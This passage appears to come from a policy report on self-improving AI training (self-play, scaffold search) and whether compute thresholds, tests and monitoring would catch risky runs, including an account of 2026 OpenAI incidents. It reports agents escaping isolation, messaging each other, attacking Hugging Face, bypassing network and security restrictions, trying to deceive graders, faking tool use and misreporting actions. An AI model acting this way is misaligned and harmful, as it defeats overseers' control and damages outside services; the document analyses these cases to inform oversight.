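With the filter off, accuracy fell below 1% in all four versions the researchers tried. In two of them, the solver earned its reward when its answers matched each other, and it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In the other two, the reward depended on the correct output, but the pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous, so the reward became a poor measure of whether an answer was correct.

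When Pu and colleagues then let 40% of the faulty programs through the filter, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. Its average on a wider mixture of tests was still 33%, slightly higher than at the start, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

They also loosened the filter in a healthy run, admitting 5% of the faulty programs after step 150. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% for the run that kept the strict filter. But a run that admitted 5% from the start had ended at about 67%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

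The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default when either the filter or the reward's connection to reality fails. It takes this claim from a study whose findings match those of Pu and colleagues, so the survey should not count as separate confirmation.

A strict filter can keep a training run stable without making the practice problems useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every proof. They gave it 3,323 target problems. For each one it had not yet solved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem for practice. A third copy, the "Guide", scored these practice problems for relevance and clarity.

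When the researchers removed the Guide, the copy that wrote the problems drifted towards long statements joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The problems were valid and the model could often solve them, but practising on them did little to help it solve the targets. Even so, the effect on the final result was modest. The curves the researchers fitted levelled off at 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

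Seeing the targets mattered more. When the model wrote practice problems without the targets or the Guide, it did no better than with ordinary RL on the targets alone. Keeping the problem-writer fixed also worked less well, because the solver soon mastered every problem the writer could produce.

Several other methods bring in material from outside the loop. R-Zero, an early successor to Absolute Zero, has a model write mathematics questions, rewards it when the solver is uncertain and penalises repetition. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a later method called R-Few adds human-labelled examples. *SPICE* (2025) draws its questions from a large collection of documents, and claims strong improvements over self-play without such a source. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes and solves optimisation problems over 15 rounds. Its accuracy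 fell from 81.6% to 72.9% when the researchers removed a store of reference problems, and to 75.1% when they stopped training the proposer. The loss from not training the proposer was 6.5 points, compared with 1.4 in Absolute Zero, so the value of a trained proposer seems to depend on the task.

People also directed the theorem-proving work more than the term "self-play" suggests. They chose the targets, and they wrote the Guide's instructions after reading problems generated in a long trial run and noting their flaws. If longer runs still need this kind of direction, an overseer could learn a good deal about a run by asking what its targets are.

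### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A higher score after RL can mean that the model has learned something new, or that it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. One way to tell the difference is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 0.01$, the model will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If RL then raised $p$ to 0.6, the skill would look new on a one-attempt test even though the original model already had it. Absolute Zero's benchmark scores come from one answer per problem, so they can't show whether RL added new skills or made existing ones more reliable.

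Yue, Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, made the best-known case that RL mostly draws out abilities a model already has. Their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* compared models before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models matched or beat them when both had many attempts.

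Some of the self-play results also suggest that training mostly draws out skills the model already has. In the filtered runs by Pu and colleagues, the model reached 67% accuracy when its reward came only from agreement between its own answers, and 71% when the reward used the correct ones. Since using the correct answers added so little, most of the rise from 14% probably came from existing skills, and part of it may simply have come from learning the expected answer format. In a small artificial language that the model had never seen in pretraining, the same methods raised accuracy only from 53% to between 60% and 63%. Absolute Zero's general model scored 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 of Alibaba's own instruction-trained version, so self-play may have drawn out the same skills that ordinary training would have.

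The theorem-proving results of Bailey and colleagues are the better evidence for new abilities, because their model had already been through large-scale RL and the easy gains were probably gone. Ordinary RL on the targets left 1,346 of them unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play with the Guide solved almost 10% of these, or about 130, after 8 million. The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary RL, which had half as many attempts and was being compared only on problems it had failed to solve. But the researchers also predict from fitted curves that ordinary RL would level off at a lower solve rate than self-play, and repeated attempts by the unchanged model did worse than self-play.

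Another of their comparisons is weaker than it sounds. The small model solved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but it had 1,600 attempts at each target (eight in each of 200 rounds), and a success in any round counted, while the large model had only four attempts per target.

On this evidence, short self-play runs seem mainly to make existing abilities more reliable, while longer runs aimed at hard targets can produce results the original model would be very unlikely to find.

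### Could tests of the base model bound the risk?

If RL could only draw out abilities the base model already had, a developer could test that model thoroughly before the run and know the worst the run could produce. The unpredictability of self-generated tasks would then matter much less, because no choice of tasks could take the system beyond a known limit.

A rare ability can be almost impossible to find by testing. Suppose a task takes 12 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 4,096 attempts, so a tester would need about 12,300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 54% of the time. One side of the dispute could say that the base model could already do every step, and the other that it could not do the task.

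Fine-tuning could bring out a rare skill in fewer attempts, but the tester would still have to know which skill to look for. Thorough testing of the base model can therefore limit the risk from anticipated skills, if the later run only makes them more reliable. It offers little protection against an unanticipated skill like the port trick.

### Would either trigger have caught this run?

Absolute Zero would not have crossed any current compute threshold. The base model's estimated pretraining compute is about one-thirteenth of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the self-play adds almost nothing to it. The European rules count a modification as significant if it uses a third of the original model's compute, and a company that had downloaded the base model would have needed more than 800 such self-play runs to reach that level. A rule that required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute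 would have applied only if each operation of self-play had been as effective as about 7,400 operations of pretraining.

Total compute was also a poor guide to the run's effects. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 while its compute total rose by at most 0.04%. Among the Qwen coding models, larger ones gained more from the same number of steps. But Llama, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points overall, less than a third as much as the slightly smaller coding model.

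Capability tests would have done better in one respect. Standard benchmarks showed the improvement in mathematics, although nobody had trained the models on it, because tests of mathematics already existed. The same benchmarks would not have revealed a new skill such as deception. Testers could also have read a useful sample of the problems the system saved, since there were at most 96,000 of them at 192 proposals per step.

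A test before release would have come late, because Python ran the model's programs from the first training step. The researchers instructed the model not to read files or use the network, and the system rejected programs that used any of 15 listed modules or functions. The list doesn't include Python's networking modules, so protection against network access depended on the model following its instructions and on how well the researchers had isolated the interpreter. They recommend running the code in a separate, safer service. The danger was slight with a small model that writes puzzles, but a more capable one would need secure isolation before the run began.

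### From small models to frontier runs

The experiments show that models with a few billion parameters can improve by training on problems they generate, when a computer can check the answers. They don't show whether a frontier model would gain as much. Gains rose with model size from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but three sizes in one family of models are too few to extend the trend to systems many times larger. Absolute Zero also started from models that had not yet been through RL. Frontier developers already use a great deal of RL, so some of the gains may no longer be available to them. The theorem-proving model made further progress after heavy RL, though only in one narrow field.

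Newer methods are moving from puzzles towards agents that act. Agent0 adds tools to the training loop, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to search for information over several steps. *Dr. Zero* reports that earlier methods needed a lot of compute for this kind of work and often did poorly on open-domain questions, partly because their data lacked variety.

The spread of self-play will also depend on what a computer can check. *SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to tasks with no single right answer by using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge. Without quality checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that exploited the reward. The survey on recursive self-improvement adds that a judge's competence limits what a model can learn from its scores.

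This suggests that self-play would reach some dangerous skills sooner than others. A developer could build the same loop around a practice computer network, where software can confirm whether an attack succeeded. Testing instructions for making a pathogen requires a laboratory, so a system training itself on that task would have to rely on a judge that might be wrong.

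## The Darwin Gödel Machine: gains without any training compute

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent by rewriting its scaffold, the code and tools around the model, without changing the model's weights. The model's training compute therefore stays the same, whereas a strict enough count would have included at least some training for Absolute Zero, which did change its model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) divides self-improving agents into those that update the model and those that update the scaffold, and describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse.

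The name comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that tests each change on a set of programming tasks and keeps many variants, including some that do badly.

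### How the search works

The search begins with one simple agent. In the main experiment, its model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite files, but only whole ones. Each iteration then produces one new agent:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
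2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent makes the requested change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. **Test the child.** It attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt a further 140.
5. **Keep or discard it.** Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. About half of the children met this standard.

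An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the search is almost as likely to build on it.

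The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tasks written by people, whereas Absolute Zero invented its own. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents, and neither the tasks nor the rules change during the run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a truly open-ended version would let the tasks develop along with the agents.

### Results on two coding benchmarks

The researchers used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, scored 51% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini powered the agents during testing, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

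The changes behind these gains were ordinary engineering. They let the agents view selected lines of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and try again if a proposed fix had changed only the tests. The agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The better agents cost more to run than the original, so part of the gain came from using more inference compute on each task.

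Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 or so tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

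The archive mattered more than self-modification. The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. When the starting agent made all the edits, so that no agent modified itself, the system still gained 19. When the full system ran without the archive, it gained only 3. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain its lead there. The researchers don't report repeated runs for SWE-bench. The size of the Polyglot gain is less certain, because the highest scorer among dozens of agents on a small set of tasks is likely to have been lucky. On the full benchmark, the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5.

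These results are from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that some of the problems had been in frontier models' training data, and that many of the tasks it checked had tests that rejected correct solutions. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed. These problems make 50% hard to interpret as a level of skill, but they matter less for the comparison between the two agents, which used the same model. Separately, o1 had access to the hidden tests when it diagnosed failures, and might have passed on hints. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had fitted themselves to particular tests.

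### Moving the scaffold to another model

The scaffold from the SWE-bench run also helped models that were not used in the search. Compared with the starting scaffold, it raised the score from 23% to 33% with o3-mini and from 19% to 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Polyglot scaffold transferred much less well, adding 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

As in the Naptime project, a better scaffold revealed ability that a plain test had missed. The newer Claude scored slightly lower than the older one in the starting scaffold but 9.5 points higher in the discovered one. A tester who used only the starting scaffold would have seen no progress between the two models.

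Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. But people who download a scaffold can benefit from it without repeating the search, and they may not take the same precautions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent received a perfect score without solving the problem. The archive keeps every code change, so people could trace how this had happened. Agents found ways around the measure more often when they could see the code that scored them, which is a reason to keep some tests secret, as the American executive order does, and to read a sample of the changes instead of relying on a rising score.

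### Successors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a newer system from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, changes how the search chooses parents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it rates an agent by how well all of its descendants perform. This is a sensible way to find agents that lead to better ones, but it gives testers little early warning because the rating depends on descendants that the search must produce first.

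The agent in Live-SWE-agent starts with a few basic tools and writes new ones while it works on a task, so it improves without a separate search, during what looks like normal use.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding and lets agents change how they propose improvements. The original used a fixed method designed by people. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves the exploration strategy using simulations built from past discoveries. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is a more recent addition to the same family.

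It is unclear how much scaffolds will matter as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that for models already good at using tools, extra hand-designed structure often adds little or makes results worse. It suggests that later training now teaches models skills that scaffolds used to supply, such as recovering from a failed step. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) raises the similar possibility that stronger models will work out their own procedures for a task.

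*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Researchers tried to train a model to do without a scaffold what a model of the same size did with one. On a puzzle game and on strings of nested brackets, neither more training data nor longer training closed the gap. But on an arithmetic task, a model that reasoned for longer matched and then overtook one with a scaffold.

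If training replaces scaffolds, the compute count will at least include that training, however small. But the extra reasoning would still be inference compute. And in the 2025 experiment, the newer Claude gained more from the discovered scaffold than the older one did, so it is too early to assume that scaffolds matter less for better models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A regulator who wants to compare a better scaffold with a larger training run needs a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score, and a new technique raises that score. Let $C'$ be the training compute that a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique. Then

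$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that explores several possible solutions, tests them and has the model reflect on its failures. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than the larger GPT-4 with a simple prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4. The gain is therefore more than

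$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{2 \times 10^{24}} = 10.$$

At each of up to eight steps, LATS called the model twice for each of five options, so a problem took about $5 \times 8 \times 2 = 80$ times as much inference compute as a single answer.

On these estimates, GPT-3.5 used a fifth of the training compute at which European duties begin, but with the scaffold it beat a model trained with twice the threshold. A gain of more than a factor of 5 would let a model with GPT-3.5's training compute match one at the threshold. Its official total would stay at $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, because the extra inference compute does not count towards it.

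Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain of more than 5 on at least one benchmark. One of them, a forerunner of Absolute Zero, trained a model on programming puzzles that the model had written itself. It achieved a gain of more than 22 for about 0.04% of the original compute, though it was compared with models that had not been fine-tuned for code.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. They relied on other papers' results, and those researchers may have chosen benchmarks that showed their technique at its best. A gain of 10 on programming problems also doesn't make a model ten times "larger" for all other tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to help across many tasks.

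The measure works especially badly for agents. A model without a scaffold cannot run code or store memories, so on some tasks no amount of extra training would let it match a model with one, and the gain would have no upper limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar problem. In the starting scaffold, the newer Claude did no better than the older one, so there is no trend for estimating how much more training would have been needed to reach 50%. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing different scaffolds on the same benchmark instead, but that measures the gain in benchmark score rather than in FLOP.

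Later estimates have the same problem. In 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed rates for converting techniques into training compute, but these rates also come from methods that people designed. If a system redesigns its own scaffold, the gain could change with every iteration.

The concept is still useful for deciding when to test. A tenfold gain would require new tests under the old fourfold rule if the developer counted scaffold improvements. But the developer may not know about them, because anyone with access to a model can build a scaffold for it. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available techniques and adding a safety buffer for future ones. Two weeks of automated search could use up part of that buffer without the developer's involvement.

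### Would the cost of the search give it away?

If open-ended search uses a lot of compute, a regulator might be able to detect it from that use alone, without counting training compute. Sheth and colleagues discuss FunSearch as an example of wasted resources. In this Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, and it took about a million iterations to find one useful rule for packing items into bins. Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended systems need resource limits that adapt as the work proceeds. Such limits would require a record of how much inference compute each customer or project uses.

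A million iterations sounds enormous, but each one can be cheap. Suppose an iteration uses 10,000 tokens and the model has 30 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the search takes

$$10^{6} \times 10^{4} \times 2 \times (30 \times 10^{9}) = 6 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or 0.006% of the European training threshold.

At an assumed average price of 3 dollars per million tokens, the 22,000 dollars spent on the Darwin Gödel Machine would buy about 7.3 billion tokens. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but with 100 billion active parameters, processing those tokens would take about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.015% of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around 50 million dollars, more than 2,000 times as much as this search. These searches are expensive for a university laboratory, but the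 current training thresholds would have to be thousands of times lower to cover them.

### What a meter on inference would catch

A sensitive meter could catch a project that ran a model heavily for weeks, and unlike a test before release, it could do so while the search was still under way. The meter would be most useful for searches much larger than the published ones, particularly if a customer's use suddenly increased with no obvious commercial reason.

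It would also flag a lot of ordinary work. Spread over two weeks, 7.3 billion tokens is about 520 million a day, as much as a software company would use if 520 programmers each had a coding agent that used a million tokens a day. Customer service and bulk translation can also run around the clock. Safety testing would be especially hard to tell apart from a search, because testers run many versions of an agent on the same tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

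The amount of compute is also a poor guide to what a search has achieved. Two of the reduced versions that Zhang and colleagues ran on SWE-bench cost about 10,000 dollars each, so a meter would have shown roughly the same compute use for both. The version with the archive but no self-modification gained 19 points, while the version without the archive gained 3.

Some searches would escape altogether. A customer could divide the work among several accounts, or run a model with published weights on its own hardware. A system like Live-SWE-agent has no separate search to measure. Once somebody has found a good scaffold, others can copy it without unusual use of compute.

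A provider could look at the pattern of requests as well as the total. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's repeats the same tasks many times with slightly different tools and instructions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what customers send to a model and what it returns, and limit access when they see a risky enhancement. But companies also rerun the same tasks to improve legitimate products.

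Suppose 10,000 customers exceed a meter's limit and 20 of them are running open-ended searches. If a check on request patterns flags 18 of the 20 but also 5% of the others, the provider has 517 customers to investigate, only 3.5% of whom are running a search. That might be manageable for a large company, though it would mean looking closely at the work of 499 customers who had done nothing unusual.

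The task is much easier for a developer that runs the search itself, because it knows which jobs belong to the search and can record the scores alongside the compute. A rise from 20% to 50% on a coding benchmark would be a good reason to run cyberattack tests on the new agent, even if the search had used hardly any compute.

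## OpenAI's training runs of 2026: which triggers fired and which did not

A developer can watch its own system while it learns, but it still has to decide which observations are serious enough to stop the work. OpenAI faced that decision repeatedly between May and September 2026. None of the runs involved is publicly known to have generated its own tasks, but they are relevant here because they were frontier RL runs in which models picked up behaviour that nobody had planned.

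The signals included capability tests, which measure what a model can do; alignment tests, which measure whether it keeps to its instructions and limits; live monitoring of a model as it works; and incidents, in which something has already gone wrong. The table omits training compute because OpenAI did not give it as the reason for any pause.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Kind | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
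| By early July | A long-running model got around its restrictions during internal use | Incident | Paused access to the model |
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Live monitoring | Did not pause |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | Live monitoring | Let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage | Incident | Repaired the service and resumed testing |
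| 19 July | A security alert led to the discovery of a large intrusion | Live monitoring, then incident | Stopped the evaluation and later paused RL training for two weeks |
| 6–7 August | A model called Astra did very well on cyberattack tests | Capability test | Paused Astra work that lacked stricter security |
| 20 September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Live monitoring and incident | Stopped the run, then paused work on its most capable models |
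| 28 September (announced) | GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions and went beyond its instructions | Alignment test | Cancelled the October release |

### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the first case, which involved an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited group of staff used it, it did things that the company's existing tests had not caught.

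On one occasion, the model was told to post its results on a public benchmark only to an internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions were to post them on a public website, and the model followed those instead, spending about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. On another occasion, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and worked around a security check that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

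OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because OpenAI already knew about these situations, the replay could not measure how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI accepts that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

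The old tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. People had decided to train this model for longer tasks, so they could have expected the tests to need revision. An open-ended system might lengthen its own tasks without anyone deciding that it should.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

By the time that post appeared, OpenAI was investigating a much worse incident. In July, agents it was testing broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

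OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to RL runs that began in May and June, for research models that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents in many of the training environments from one another and from the internet. From 12 May the agents found ways to leave each other messages, and later that month they found a route to the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May.

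Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded a shared service. The security team's repair happened to erase the agents' messages, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were in contact again, and on 11 July they began the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate.

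About seven weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop. The people who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The signals arrived in time, but no one stopped the tests because of them. OpenAI already had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, and it is now adding clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. OpenAI writes in its public post that some of the early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but its technical report of the same day uses the weaker "could have", which describes a missed opportunity rather than a failure to act.

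OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its frontier training runs, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI revised the system after the incident and made the estimate with hindsight.

When OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that contributed to the main model, it found that attempts to locate hidden files, inspect grading code and probe the limits of tools had become more frequent as training went on. The training then reinforced this behaviour. These attempts looked much like the later attack, although early steps can look nothing like what they lead to. A developer who tracked the rate of these attempts during the run could have seen it rising and taken it as a warning.

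### Tasks that nobody could solve

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a fixed set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. They soon worked out the hidden answers by other means. They then wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they began looking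 for ways to deceive the scorer.

The two accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it also discusses the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, the effort could not have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI had not implemented the check they were trying to evade.

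People had written these tasks and could read every one, but they still led to behaviour that nobody had planned. Self-generated tasks could add to the problem. Absolute Zero's proposer earns the most reward when one attempt in eight succeeds. If a similar system wrote an impossible task and one of the eight attempts cheated without the grader noticing, the task would earn the maximum reward, and the system would learn to write more tasks like it. Absolute Zero's short Python puzzles gave its models little room to cheat, but an agent with tools and a network connection would have far more.

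### The Critical finding for Astra

A capability threshold did work as OpenAI had designed it when the company tested Astra, a model that was still in development and had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the tests. After a few days of results and some expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack.

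A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Because Critical requires safeguards during development, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

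OpenAI took until 1 September to conclude that Astra had in fact crossed the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Its training data might have contained some of the answers, so the testers built a second benchmark from 20 flaws made public more recently. On that benchmark, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

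The company treated an unclear result as a positive one. If it had waited for this evidence before acting, work on Astra would have continued under the older controls for another 25 days.

OpenAI, however, had listed cyberattack as a danger in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, so people had more than two and a half years to build tests and agree on what a worrying result would look like. No threshold would have applied to the port trick. Even for cyberattack, the tests could only find the skill after Astra had acquired it, and the published results don't show how long after.

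### Why the training stopped in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down.

OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, ties the two-week pause to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Most likely, the incident caused the two-week pause and both developments contributed to the longer hold, which ended on 28 August.

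OpenAI called the largest run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold. If it had not, the hold was the only one of these measures that came before the training it was meant to control.

### A training run stopped in September

The next pause began with a much smaller event. On 20 September, an agent in an RL run had to use a set of clues to answer a question about the writer of a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and no access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes the company's report, says that when the agent's searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's data. It then found a gap in the network restrictions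 and consulted an outside chatbot. It sent the chatbot a test question and then 18 more questions, including four that asked for ways to reach the web.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, because an alert reached a human reviewer. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it ought to have stopped. They ended it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

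OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's incident report links the wider pause to this event. A security alert in June had not led OpenAI to stop even one evaluation. The 19 questions to a chatbot in September probably did little harm in themselves, but they led the company to stop most of its frontier research.

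OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". Hide-and-seek had suggested that someone who knows the reward can at least predict the purpose of a new strategy. That was still true here, since the agent was looking for an answer to its question. But someone who knew that the reward discouraged a method could not be sure that the model would avoid it.

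The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the training resumed without internet access.

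On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Live monitoring caught the September run, so an undetected gap in it would be especially serious.

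### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the last of these decisions because of alignment test results. On 28 September, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model deceived people more often than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

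NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The long-running model was likewise more persistent and less likely to stay within limits. Two models are too few to show that training against laziness makes models exceed limits, but a developer would have good reason to measure both together.

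Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. A good result for one version evidently does not carry over to the next, which would matter a lot in a run that produced new versions continuously. OpenAI also shelved only the release, and planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with RL, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

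### What compute could have told anyone

Some or all of these models may have exceeded the legal compute thresholds, which may have placed legal duties on OpenAI. But knowing that a model crossed a threshold in pretraining cannot tell anyone how its behaviour will change during RL months later. The main model behind the July attack was "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", so its size would have given OpenAI little reason to single it out.

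The attack also fell into two of the gaps in the European rules, because the model was only for internal research and the agents were taking a test used only to measure the model.

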